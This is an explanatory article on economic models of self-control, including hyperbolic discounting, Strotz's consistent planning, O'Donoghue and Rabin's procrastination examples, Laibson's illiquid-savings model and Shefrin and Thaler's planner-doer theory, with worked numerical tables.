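# Multiple-self, planner–doer and intertemporal bargaining models of internal conflict

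## What does it mean to treat one person as several agents?

Multiple-self models, which come mostly from economics and psychology, explain self-control problems by describing a single person as two or more decision-makers whose wishes conflict. At noon, for example, someone may want to skip dessert at dinner but know that they will want it and eat it when dinner comes. People also limit their own options, by keeping no chocolate in the house or asking a friend to ration their cigarettes. Textbook economics has trouble explaining such behavior because it assumes that each consumer has one stable ranking of the options, and someone with a stable ranking never gains by having fewer of them.

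Theorists divide a person into agents in different ways. Some treat the person at each moment as a separate agent with its own preferences. Others put a far-sighted planner over a series of short-sighted "doers", and the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a population of interests that bargain with one another. All of them start from roughly the same pattern of behaviour. The economist Thomas Schelling was particularly careful to define the limits of this pattern in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982).

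### Changing moods and warring preferences

Schelling's definition concerns a specific act at a specific time. The person's preference about the act changes when that time comes. If they could make a binding decision beforehand, they would decide against the choice they know they will otherwise make. His examples are dessert, a cigarette with coffee, a second glass of wine and the late film on television. His longer list includes scratching, procrastinating, stage fright, beating one's children while drunk, and attempted suicide.

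Many ordinary changes in what people want fall outside the definition. People like different food at breakfast and at dinner, and someone can be a warrior by day and a romantic by night without any conflict between the two. A person deciding in summer whether to book a winter ski holiday tries to satisfy the preferences they expect to have in winter. The ski trip may compete with a week at the seaside for the same money, but Schelling treats that as a budgeting problem rather than a conflict.

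Two hotel guests may both expect to want to watch the late film but plan for that desire in opposite ways. One makes sure the room has a television so they can satisfy the desire, while the other asks for a room without one so they can't. Schelling would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

Schelling suggests that ordinarily it is as if a timeless "superself" watched over a series of momentary selves and treated them evenhandedly, the way a parent divides things among children. In the cases that interest him, he finds no superself, only impermanent selves that take turns in command, and at least some of them care strongly about what happens during another's turn. For example, a smoker who worries about their lungs wants not to smoke even at the times when they will want to. Two other writers on the divided consumer, Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis, do include a superself, and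 Schelling isn't sure whether they differ from him in what they see or only in method.

Schelling had given a simpler example two years earlier in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*. As a boy, he saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and resolved to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. The warm boy who made that decision at bedtime became a cold boy in the night, who was too cold to fetch the blanket, cursed the warm boy and swore to put it back the next day. But at the next bedtime the warm boy chose again, and he always made the same choice. It isn't obvious which of the two had better judgment, and Schelling never quite loses that doubt.

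### How waiting changes the value of a reward

The diner in the dessert case doesn't need new information to change their mind. They know at noon how the dessert will taste and how they will feel about it afterwards. The most common explanation for the change is how people discount future rewards.

In the standard test, a person chooses between a smaller reward that comes sooner (smaller-sooner) and a larger one that comes later (larger-later), such as 50 units on a certain day or 100 units three days after that. The units should measure enjoyment rather than money because, as Ericson and Laibson (2018) stress in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the field, the theory concerns when people feel pleasures and pains. Someone with savings may hardly care which day a payment reaches the bank.

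Exponential discounting reduces the value of a future reward by the same proportion for each unit of delay. If A is the size of the reward, D the delay in days and δ a number between 0 and 1, its present value is

V = A × δ^D

Hyperbolic discounting divides the reward by a quantity that grows with the delay, where k measures how impatient the person is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods the weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. When the new parameter, β, is below 1, it reduces the weight of every later period by the same fraction, on top of the ordinary discounting by δ.

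Here are the present values of the two rewards, the 50 first and the 100 second, as the day of the smaller one approaches.

| Days until the smaller reward | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.5) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.4, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.4 and 25.4 | 8.3 and 13.3 | 20 and 40 |
| 1 | 45.0 and 65.6 | 33.3 and 33.3 | 20 and 40 |
| 0 | 50.0 and 72.9 | 50 and 40 | 50 and 40 |

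Ten days before the smaller reward is due, the hyperbolic chooser prefers the 100, valuing it at 13.3 and the 50 at 8.3. When the 50 becomes available, the 100 is still three days off and worth only 100 / 2.5 = 40, so the chooser now prefers the 50. The two rewards are valued equally, at 33.3, one day before the smaller one is due. This switch, which occurs without any new information, is called a preference reversal.

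The exponential chooser never reverses preference. The 100 always comes three days after the 50, so the ratio of their values is 2δ³ every day. If δ is above about 0.79, the person prefers the 100 throughout. A more impatient person, with a δ of 0.7 for example, takes the 50, but intended to all along. The reversal therefore comes from a discount rate that depends on how near the reward is, not from impatience as such. For the hyperbolic chooser in the table, that rate is 50 per cent a day for an immediate reward and about 8 per cent a day for one ten days away.

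The quasi-hyperbolic version is a simplification that economists find easier to work with. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) used it to study saving. He took the formula from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had devised it to model how much each generation cares about the ones after it. The mathematics stays the same when the generations are replaced with one person at different dates. This version does change when the preference switches. In the table, the person prefers the 100 right through the day before and switches only when the 50 becomes immediate, because β reduces the value of both rewards equally until one of them is available now. The switch also requires a fairly strong preference for immediate rewards. With the values Laibson uses for his illustrative curve, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the 100 would still be worth about 58 at the moment of choice, so the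 person would wait.

When the stakes are closer together, a much weaker present bias is enough to reverse a choice. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On April 1, most people would be inclined to put the work off. If δ is 1, any β below 7/8 produces this reversal.

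Differences in discounting probably don't explain everything on Schelling's list. Schelling finds the idea that the two selves differ only in their discount rates strained at the extremes. A person furiously scratching their hives, knowing that worse itching will follow almost at once, would have to discount the future at something like 100 per cent an hour or a minute. He also suggests that a person who resolves to run three miles before breakfast may have a long view of old age, or may just have a short memory of how nasty it is to gasp for breath every morning. Panic on the high diving board and failing to wake up properly don't seem to have much to do with discounting either.

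A declining discount rate does not prove that a person is in conflict. Ericson and Laibson describe someone perfectly patient who fears that a promised reward may never arrive and doesn't know how large that risk is. The longer the promise holds, the lower the person estimates the risk to be, and their choices can trace out a hyperbolic curve. But this person doesn't object to their later choices and would never pay to restrict them.

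### Strotz and the plan that will not keep

The economist Robert Strotz, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956, often dated 1955), worked out how a person must discount the future to be able to trust their own plans. He imagined someone with a fixed stock of something to consume over time, who draws up the best possible plan today. He then asked whether that person, free to reconsider later, would still want to follow the plan if everything had turned out as expected.

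Strotz separated two reasons for caring more about one date than another. Someone may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, which remains true as the date approaches. They may also give September 26 a low weight because it is months away, but that reason weakens as the date gets closer. Only the second kind of reason can lead them to change their plans. They will keep to a plan if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as both draw nearer. If λ(x) is the weight a person puts on enjoyment x days ahead, with λ(0) = 1, this requires λ(x + h) = λ(x)λ(h) for every x and h. The discount functions that meet this condition are exponential, with the form δ^x, and Strotz called this the "harmony case". Among people whose discounting depends on distance in time, only exponential discounters will keep to their plans.

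The hyperbolic chooser fails the test. Ten days ahead, a unit of enjoyment on the later date counts for 0.8 of a unit on the earlier one (6 divided by 7.5). When the earlier date arrives, it counts for only 0.4. The larger reward is twice the smaller, so the person prefers to wait only while this figure is above 0.5, and it falls below 0.5 before the earlier date arrives. Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when a person will later want to abandon the plan that now seems best, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

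Ericson and Laibson point out that exponential discounting is sufficient for consistency but not necessary, so people overstate the result when they say that any departure from the exponential formula makes a person inconsistent. If a person always gives particular calendar dates the same odd weights, as in the birthday example, the plan holds.

Strotz didn't think the inconsistent planner was irrational. He argued that today's person has a different discount function from yesterday's, the same curve shifted forward in time, and so has no reason to follow yesterday's plan merely because it was once the best. He went further and described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", comparing the person to a family of brothers living off an estate. The oldest brother divides each year's income, giving his own weight to every brother's happiness. Each year the oldest dies and the next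 takes over, with his own weights. Strotz thought there was no plain answer to what the consumer wants over a lifetime, just as there is none to what the family wants over the whole period.

### Ulysses, and knowing what one will do

Strotz opened his article with a line from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures everyone who hears it to their death. On the advice of the enchantress Circe, he stops his sailors' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. When he hears the song he does beg, but the sailors keep him tied.

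Ulysses uses precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices, and the rope is his commitment device. In a modern example, Strotz took his university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned. Schelling describes the Christmas savings account, which commits the customer to weekly deposits until November and sometimes pays less interest than an ordinary account. He also describes a company dining room that serves only what people ordered by telephone at 9:30 that morning, soon after breakfast. Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. He attributed this to uncertainty, since people who don't know what they will want, or what chances will come up, have good reason to keep their options open.

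Precommitment also requires a person to foresee that their preferences will change. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two extreme types, which they trace to Strotz and Pollak. A sophisticated person knows exactly what their later selves will want. A naive person has the same preferences but believes their later selves will want what they want now. If both discount hyperbolically and consider the choice between the 50 and the 100 ten days ahead, the naive person expects to wait for the 100, does nothing to commit to it, and takes the 50 when the day comes. The sophisticated person knows that without a commitment they will take the 50, worth 8.3 today, instead of the 100, worth 13.3. A device that locks in the 100 is therefore worth up to 5 of today's units to them, but nothing to the naive person, who already expects to wait.

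Most people are presumably somewhere between sophisticated and naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs as signs of sophistication, and smokers who fail to quit today but predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow as a sign of naivety. Ericson and Laibson express the middle ground numerically. For example, a partly naive person whose true β is 0.6 might believe it will be 0.8 from tomorrow. Such a person may want a commitment device but choose one too weak to hold them.

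Foreseeing a change in preference may not be enough to justify binding oneself against it. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, describe a man who shops for dinner at three in the afternoon, when he prefers fish, knowing that he will prefer meat at dinner time. The change in preference alone gives him no reason to buy the fish. By contrast, a person who always orders too much in restaurants, because of hunger and the smell from the kitchen, might order the right amount by telephone in the afternoon. Binding oneself looks sensible in this case, but only because the person regards the afternoon preference as correct. Shefrin and Thaler conclude that Strotz implicitly assumed the earlier preference to be "right", and that his mathematics did not justify this assumption. The objection seems fair as a point about justification, but it matters less for prediction,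 since an earlier self that can bind the later one may well do so whether or not it is right.

### Selves in turn and selves at once

Their complaint led Shefrin and Thaler to borrow a distinction from Donald McIntosh, who had examined economists' utility theory from a psychological standpoint in a 1969 book. McIntosh used "discontinuity" of purpose for preferences that change over time, and "incoherence" of purpose for conflict at a single moment, when more than one system of preferences influences a person.

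Strotz's model has only discontinuity between successive selves, with the person at each moment treated as a separate decision-maker. Laibson's model of consumption and O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of procrastination are of the same kind. The diner has a single overall preference at any given time, against the dessert at noon and for it at eight o'clock. Because no part of the diner still opposes the dessert at eight, the noon self can influence the outcome only beforehand, by binding the later self or by choosing a plan that the later self will want to carry out.

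Many people would say that this leaves out the struggle. Shefrin and Thaler agree, and follow McIntosh in arguing that self-control makes no sense unless the mind contains at least two partly independent sources of motivation, one to control the other. This is a model of simultaneous selves, in which two or more systems of preference are active in a person at the same moment. It allows a person to resist the dessert at the table, though doing so can take effort. Ericson and Laibson trace the idea to Plato's charioteer, who drives one noble horse and one unruly one, and to Adam Smith's contrast between the passions and an impartial spectator for whom a pleasure next week counts as much as one today.

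A change of mind also means something different in each picture. If the selves exist one after another, the person's preferences reverse. If they exist at the same time, the far-sighted self may want the same thing throughout but lose to another self. Ericson and Laibson find it hard to say whether a person with simultaneous selves has consistent preferences. The long-run self usually does, but it would be odd to say so of the selves as a group.

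Schelling's cases don't settle whether the selves alternate or exist at the same time. He thinks the willing spirit and the weak flesh often alternate, and the two boys in his blanket example never meet. But he also describes a dieter on a midnight binge who stuffs his mouth as if his conscience might stop him at any moment, and who seems to be of two minds at once.

Few of these authors claim that a person literally contains several people. Shefrin and Thaler write that individuals behave "as if" they had two sets of preferences. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later built a model with a patient long-run self and a series of impulsive short-run selves, but they allow that it can be read as one self with two interacting subsystems. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe separate agents as a modelling strategy on which researchers have converged. Laibson jokingly asks readers to blame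 any mistakes in his article on his self of the previous period. On this reading, a multiple-self model is a claim about behaviour, namely that people handle their own future conduct much as they would handle another person's.

In 1980 Schelling said he meant nothing "mysterious or philosophically profound" by his two selves. Two years later he was less sure. If pressed, he would still insist only that people behave "as if" they had two selves, but the more he thought about how drugs, surgery and body chemistry can affect a person's values, the more he wondered whether there was any reason to rule out that the two selves were literally real.

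## What happens when each moment's self acts for itself?

A person who expects to abandon today's plan, and can't bind themselves to it, can reject every plan that a later self would break and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz called this "consistent planning". Economists now model it as a game in which the self of each period is a separate player. Each player chooses what to do in one period, cares about what happens in other periods, and can't dictate what later players do.

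Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, give the example of a tree that bears one fruit in each period. Its owner can eat the fruit unripe at once, or leave it for one more period and enjoy it twice as much. Suppose β is 0.4 and δ is 1. To the present self, unripe fruit now is worth 1 and ripe fruit next period is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so it eats the fruit now. It would like all the later selves to wait, because it discounts all future periods equally and ripe fruit tastes better. But each later self faces the same choice, so the owner eats unripe fruit for as long as the tree lives. This is an intrapersonal equilibrium because each self does what it likes best, given what the later selves will do.

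### From generations to selves

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, set up a game of this kind between generations. Each generation cares about its descendants, though less than about itself. It decides how much to save but can't control how much the next generation will save. The "second-best" in the title is the best a generation can do without that control.

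Laibson applied their formula to a single consumer, and O'Donoghue and Rabin applied it to a task that a person must do exactly once. These uses made it harder to assume that each self expects later selves to follow their own preferences. A generation can hardly expect its grandchildren to put their grandparents' wishes first, but people do seem to expect something like this of themselves when they promise to start a diet on Monday. The model therefore needs to specify what each self believes about the later ones, and its prediction can depend heavily on that belief.

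### A report due within four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who usually goes to the cinema on Saturdays. Over the next four Saturdays, the local cinema is showing a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and a Johnny Depp film, which this person values at 3, 5, 8 and 13. They have to miss one of the films to write a report for work, and they lose the value of whichever film they miss. The reward for the report comes later and doesn't depend on when they write it. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, a loss on the current Saturday counts in full and a loss on any later Saturday counts half.

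A consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday and misses only the mediocre film.

To find what a sophisticated person does, we work backwards from the last self. The fourth self has no choice and writes the report at a loss of 13. The third self compares a loss of 8 now with half of 13, which is 6.5, and goes to the cinema. The second self foresees that the report will otherwise wait until the fourth Saturday, so it compares 5 with 6.5 and writes it. The first self knows that the second will write the report, so it compares 3 with half of 5, which is 2.5, and goes to see the mediocre film, leaving the report for the second Saturday.

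The naive person expects later selves to do whatever looks best today.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, to the sophisticated person | Cost of waiting, to the naive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects to write on Saturday 2) | 2.5 (expects to write on Saturday 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (expects to write on Saturday 4) | 4 (expects to write on Saturday 3) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects to write on Saturday 4) | 6.5 (expects to write on Saturday 4) |
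| 4 | 13 | No choice | No choice |

Waiting looks better to the naive person on each of the first three Saturdays, so they write the report on the fourth and miss the Depp film. The naive and sophisticated person act differently on the second Saturday only because they hold different beliefs about the third. The sophisticated person foresees that their third self would put the report off again, so they write it on the second Saturday, and the third self never has to choose.

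### When self-knowledge does harm

Suppose the same person has a coupon for one film and no money for any others. The values 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now immediate rewards for seeing the films. The consistent person waits for the Depp film. The naive person also plans to wait, and skips the first two films because half of 13 is more than either 3 or 5. On the third Saturday they see the great film instead, because 8 now is worth more to them than half of 13 later.

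The sophisticated person does worst. They know that the third self would take the 8, so the second self would compare 5 with half of 8 and take the 5. The first self therefore compares 3 with half of 5 and goes to the mediocre film. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unwinding to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Both would gain from cooperating throughout, but each expects the other to defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

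O'Donoghue and Rabin measure the harm from the standpoint of an imaginary earlier self who gives every Saturday equal weight, a standard other economists dispute. But in this example, even the self who sees the mediocre film would prefer the naive person's outcome. That self values the mediocre film at 3, the great film at 4 and the Depp film at 6.5, so it would accept a commitment to either of the other two.

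In this model, a sophisticated person never does the task later than a naive person with the same preferences. Acting sooner helps when the temptation is to put off something unpleasant, but does harm when the temptation is to grab something pleasant. The difference can be large even if the present bias is slight. Suppose no reward or cost exceeds X. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated person loses at most X(1 − β)/β from the bias, which is a ninth of X if β is 0.9. A naive person with the same β can lose nearly 2X, given enough periods, by making one small postponement after another. When rewards are immediate, the naive person's loss stays small and the sophisticated person can lose nearly 2X.

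Sophisticated people can also overcorrect. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss that day's sport on television. The finished paper is worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 if they write it on Saturday or Sunday, while the missed sport is worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. A consistent person chooses Saturday, which has the highest net gain, 10. With β = 1/2, a sophisticated person foresees putting the work off on Saturday and doing it on Sunday, for a net gain of 5. So they write the paper on Friday, for a net gain of 9, which is earlier than someone with no self-control problem would write it.

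The same kind of reasoning can lead them to accept a loss for no reward. Suppose a task can be done in any one of three successive periods, with an immediate reward of 0, 5 or 1 and a later loss of 1, 8 or 0, respectively. Doing it in the third period brings a reward of 1 and no loss. But the second self would do it for the immediate 5 and leave later selves with the loss of 8. To prevent this, the first self does the task at once, for no reward and a later loss of 1. No one with consistent preferences would do that, so such behaviour would be evidence of inconsistent preferences even where people can't buy a commitment device.

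Self-knowledge can also help people when rewards are immediate. If the rewards in three successive periods are 6, 11 and 21 and a sophisticated person may take only one, they take the 6. If they must take two, in different periods, they wait and get 11 and 21. Skipping the 6 leaves them two rewards to take in the last two periods, so taking the 11 no longer means giving up the 21. A naive person in the same position takes the 6, expecting to hold out for the 21, and then takes the 11. O'Donoghue and Rabin apply this example to spending: a sophisticated person with one dollar spends it immediately, but with two dollars spends nothing in the first period.

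O'Donoghue and Rabin's general rule is that self-knowledge helps when expecting to misbehave later makes misbehaving now look more harmful, and hurts when it makes misbehaving now look less harmful. For example, someone who is sure of eventually becoming addicted may decide that they might as well start today. O'Donoghue and Rabin still suspect that self-knowledge does more good than harm in most settings, including addiction. They are also wary of taking the complete unwinding literally, because it requires every self to be certain that all later selves are weak. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a little uncertainty about the other player can sustain cooperation for a long time. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each self moves only once and so can't build up a reputation. A self would have to infer from what earlier selves did how the next one is likely to behave.

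### Golden eggs

Laibson's consumer is sophisticated and can hold savings in two forms. The consumer can spend the liquid asset at once, but selling the illiquid one, or borrowing against it, takes one period. Laibson compares illiquid assets, such as houses and pensions, to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they bring large benefits over time but lose much of their value if the owner tries to get everything out immediately. By his count, more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was illiquid.

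The delay protects illiquid savings because today's self can't spend them today. It can only release some for tomorrow. When it does, it weighs tomorrow against later days, and β reduces the value of all those days equally. Present bias therefore doesn't affect the decision, and even a very present-biased self manages the illiquid account patiently. In Laibson's model of a whole economy, the long-run stock of capital doesn't depend on β.

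Each self therefore leaves its successor only as much ready cash as it wants spent, and the successor spends all of it. This protection doesn't cover wages, which go to whichever self is in charge on payday. Laibson illustrates this with a consumer whose income alternates predictably between high and low on a rising trend, and who starts with savings worth about three times the high income. The consumer draws on savings only in the low-income periods, and not by enough to make up the difference. For every 1 per cent change in income, consumption changes by about 0.4 per cent, although the consumer is well off and knew the change was coming.

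Laibson assumes that people can't solve this problem with a contract obliging tomorrow's self to save part of its wages, because tomorrow's self would want to renegotiate and because American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty unless it reflects a real loss to the other party. Here the other party loses nothing when the saver fails to save.

Easy credit removes the protection that illiquid assets provide, because people who can borrow immediately against their houses and pensions can spend that wealth as readily as cash. Between 1970 and 1989, the share of American families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16 to 54 per cent. Laibson calculates that instant borrowing, with β at 0.6, would eventually reduce the nation's capital from 3 times annual output to 2.7 times and raise the interest rate from 4 to 5.3 per cent. The actual ratio of national wealth to output averaged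 3.2 from 1946 to 1984 and had fallen to 2.8 by 1994.

The size and timing fit well, but much else changed in the 1980s. Hatsopoulos, Krugman and Poterba, whose earlier study Laibson discusses, attribute most of the fall in saving to households receiving a larger share of national income as cash. The golden eggs model could explain why households spent that cash so readily, but not why they received more of it.

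In Laibson's model, being allowed to borrow can hurt a consumer, whereas standard theory implies that it can only help. The present self gains because it can spend more, but loses because all the later selves can too. To accept instant credit, the present self would need a single payment worth 9 per cent of a year's output if β is 0.6, or 1.6 per cent if β is 0.8. A self with β close enough to zero would welcome the credit and spend nearly everything. These figures leave out the value of being able to borrow in an emergency, which can't arise in a model where everyone knows the future.

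The model also predicts that people will have no money left in the bank after their spending, but most people do. Laibson suggests that they keep some cash for unexpected needs. He also admits that some people may control themselves through willpower or personal rules, without illiquid assets.

### More than one equilibrium

The cinema examples each have a single solution mainly because there is a last Saturday. Working backwards requires a final self whose choice doesn't depend on any other self's, and an open-ended future has no final self. O'Donoghue and Rabin also assume that a person who is indifferent between acting and waiting will act, but this matters little because exact ties are rare.

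Suppose the fruit tree lives forever, and set δ at 0.9 so that the value of an endless supply of fruit is finite. If all the later selves will eat unripe fruit whatever happens, the present self compares 1 now with 0.4 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.72 next period, and eats now. Eating unripe fruit forever is therefore an equilibrium.

But suppose each later self will wait if every self before it has waited, and will eat unripe fruit if any earlier self has failed to wait. Waiting now leads to ripe fruit in every future period, which is worth 7.2 in total to the present self. Eating now leads to unripe fruit today and in every future period, which is worth 4.6. The present self therefore waits, as does each later self. This is also an equilibrium, with the same tree and preferences. It would not be an equilibrium if the tree had a known last fruit, because the self in charge of that fruit would eat it unripe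 whatever the others had done, and the self before would then have no reason to wait either.

In earlier work on saving without commitment devices, Laibson found several equilibria of this sort, some better than others for all the selves, and suggested that they might be a model of willpower. But a person's preferences, including their exact β and δ, don't determine which equilibrium they will be in, and Laibson called the choice among them unresolved. In the golden eggs model he avoids this problem by proving that the equilibrium is unique when life has a known end and income doesn't vary too much. For an endless life, he uses the equilibrium that the finite one approaches as life gets longer. This gives him a definite prediction, but he chose that equilibrium for mathematical convenience, and a person who had settled into the patient pattern would behave quite differently.

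### Selves that last only an instant

The results of these models may depend on whether a period is a week or a year. Strotz tried to avoid this choice by treating time as continuous. He concluded that a consistent planner should behave like an exponential discounter, applying their actual discount rate for the immediate future to all dates. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.5 per day would then plan their whole life at a discount rate of 50 per cent a day. But in Strotz's derivation, each self can only rearrange consumption within its own moment, with the total for that moment already fixed. Each self can't take anything from later selves, though one would expect an impatient self to do so.

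He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, a survey of the later mathematics, explain why it took about fifty years to define the equilibrium properly. A self that controls a single instant can't affect anything, just as turning on a tap for no time at all produces no water. No self could gain by deviating from any plan, so every plan would count as an equilibrium. Ivar Ekeland, Ali Lazrak, Traian Pirvu, Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci solved the problem in a series of papers from 2006 onwards. They let each self control a short interval of length ε and look at its gain per unit of time. If J is the value that the self puts on a course of action, a plan is an equilibrium when

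[J(deviate for ε, then follow the plan) − J(follow the plan)] / ε

doesn't stay above zero in the limit as ε shrinks, for any deviation at any time. The test is slightly lenient. A deviation whose gain shrinks in proportion to ε² will pass it, and He and Zhou say only that the person has "little incentive" to deviate.

This work also shows that a person's selves can conflict even when none of them is impatient. An investor may want final wealth with a high expected value and a low variance. As prices move, the expected value changes, and the investor's later self measures variance around the new value, so the earlier self's plan may no longer be the best one. People who give small probabilities too much weight can face a similar conflict, and may accept a long series of unfavourable bets in a casino.

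The predicted behaviour can also depend on how a strategy is defined. A strategy can be a rule that responds to circumstances, such as spending a tenth of whatever is in the account, or a fixed schedule of amounts. For a consistent person, the best rule and the best schedule lead to the same behaviour. When the selves disagree, the equilibrium in rules can be very different from the equilibrium in schedules, because spending more today changes what later selves will spend if they follow a rule, but not if they follow a schedule.

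### Nobody acts for the whole person

In these games, the selves' choices can produce an outcome that none of them wanted. For example, each self who eats unripe fruit would have liked the others to wait. Caliendo and Findley point out that when there are many selves, each has so little influence that the equilibrium can be far from what any of them wants.

Precommitment lets the earliest self impose its preferences on later selves, which isn't the same as acting for all of them. O'Donoghue and Rabin assign their long-run view to a self they call fictitious, who lives in a period with no decisions to make. Strotz thought the conflict between selves made consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences should determine what they get, meaningless for decisions over time. He asked at which date a person's wishes should count if they set up an irrevocable trust and later try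 to revoke it.

A model with only one self at each moment can explain why someone leaves a tempting dessert uneaten if the self at the table expects later selves to follow its example, or if an earlier self has made the dessert too expensive. It can't explain the restraint as a struggle at the table, because only one self is there.

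## How does a far-sighted planner control short-sighted doers?

A person struggles over dessert at the table only if some part of them opposes eating it. Shefrin and Thaler give this role to a planner, modelling a person as an organisation with one planner and one "doer" for each period of life. They published the final version of the theory in 1981, and Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, counts it as the first economic model of this kind. When Thaler won the economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described the model as part of his second main contribution.

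### One planner, many doers

Each doer is in charge for one period and decides how much the person consumes in it. The doer's satisfaction, Z, depends only on that period's consumption, c. Each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the one before but always adds something, so a doer never has enough. The planner consumes nothing. Its utility, V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), depends on the satisfaction of all T doers, who share a lifetime budget:

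c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ Y

Y is the person's lifetime earnings. Shefrin and Thaler leave out interest for simplicity and assume that the person can borrow freely against future income. If nothing stops the first doer, it therefore spends all of Y at once and leaves nothing for the others. Completely selfish doers are an extreme case that keeps the mathematics simple. The model only needs doers who care relatively more about current consumption than the planner does.

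The planner can restrain a doer in two ways. It can impose a rule that narrows the doer's options, such as an annuity that pays a fixed amount each period or, less strictly, a ban on borrowing. Or it can leave the doer free to choose but change what the doer wants. Shefrin and Thaler represent this second method by a parameter, θ, which they suggest thinking of as guilt. Raising θ weakens the doer's appetite, so that at some point the doer wants no more, but it also reduces the doer's pleasure. They assume that the planner can't make a doer content with less without making it less happy.

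For each doer, the planner does best by raising the level of guilt, θ, until the loss from a little more would equal the gain. More guilt makes that doer consume less and enjoy each unit less, but it leaves later doers with more to spend and less need for guilt.

For example, suppose a life has two periods and 16 units to spend, the satisfaction from consuming c is √c − θc, and the planner adds the two periods' satisfactions together. Guilt makes the first doer stop at c = 1/(4θ²), where its satisfaction is √c/2, half what the same consumption would give without guilt. The second doer needs no guilt because nobody comes after it. The planner therefore chooses c to maximise √c/2 + √(16 − c), which gives c = 3.2 and a θ of about 0.28.

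| Method of control | First doer consumes | Second doer consumes | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Guilt | 3.2 | 12.8 | 4.47 |
| A rule giving each doer 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.66 |

Guilt is better than no control but much worse than the rule. It also makes the first doer consume far less than an equal share, because the planner values consumption more when the person can enjoy it without guilt.

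### The owner and the employee

Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank to explain why people sometimes rely on guilt, even if rules are much better.

When the owner handles loan applications personally, they run each one through a credit-scoring program and also interview the applicant. Interviews reveal things that aren't on the form, such as nervousness at a particular question, and the extra accuracy is worth the time. The owner then hires an employee who is just as good at judging applicants. The owner may now do better to rely on the score alone, even though it is less accurate, because the employee doesn't keep the profits and may be careless, lazy or dishonest.

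As a compromise, the owner can let the employee decide only the borderline cases, or forbid loans to the employee's friends and relatives. Alternatively, the owner can leave the employee free to decide but check a random sample of the interviews, or tie the employee's pay to the department's profits. Economists call the profit lost through this conflict of interest an agency cost. In the two-period example, the equivalent loss is the difference between 5.66 and 4.47.

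Shefrin and Thaler predict that people will manage themselves by the same methods, and they find examples of each. A compulsory pension is a nearly pure rule. Academics change their own incentives to write a paper by agreeing to present it at a conference. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus payable on graduation. Dieters who turn down invitations to lavish dinners remove a whole class of decisions, much as Ulysses did for his sailors, who couldn't be tied up because they had to row. Rules also have drawbacks, since someone else may have to enforce them and it is hard to list every justified exception in advance.

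Christmas clubs fit the theory well, since people joined them even though for many years they paid no interest. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that members joined because they would otherwise have saved too little for presents. If members had only wanted to avoid deciding how much to put aside, they would have expected to save about as much without a club.

People also follow rules that nobody enforces. Many students refused subsidised loans at 3 per cent even though they could have put the money in a savings account for a sure profit. Other people took out "passbook loans", borrowing against their own savings at a higher rate than the savings earned, instead of withdrawing the money. A personal ban on borrowing would explain the refusals, and a ban on running down savings would explain the passbook loans.

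Shefrin and Thaler use such rules to reinterpret a survey in Denver by Mordecai Kurz, Robert Spiegelman and Richard West. Respondents said how large a bonus they would need today to give up $100 in a year. Their answers implied average discount rates of between 36 and 122 per cent a year, depending on the group and the question. People that impatient should have been eager to borrow at 5 to 20 per cent, the rates most thought they could get, but 81 per cent said they wouldn't borrow $1,000 in cash at the rates they expected to pay. Kurz, Spiegelman and West concluded that interviews exaggerate impatience. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that the answers may be genuine, because a person's rules about money don't cover special cases such as a bonus.

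Shefrin and Thaler's theory also predicts that a compulsory pension will raise total saving, because people won't cut their other saving by the full amount of the pension. Phillip Cagan found in 1965 that people with pensions saved more in other ways too. Alicia Munnell reworked his data in 1974 and found almost no effect on other saving, so the pension was still nearly all extra saving. But people who like saving may look for employers who offer pensions, and Shefrin and Thaler knew of no study that had dealt directly with this problem. Standard theory makes no clear prediction here, so the results do little to distinguish the two theories.

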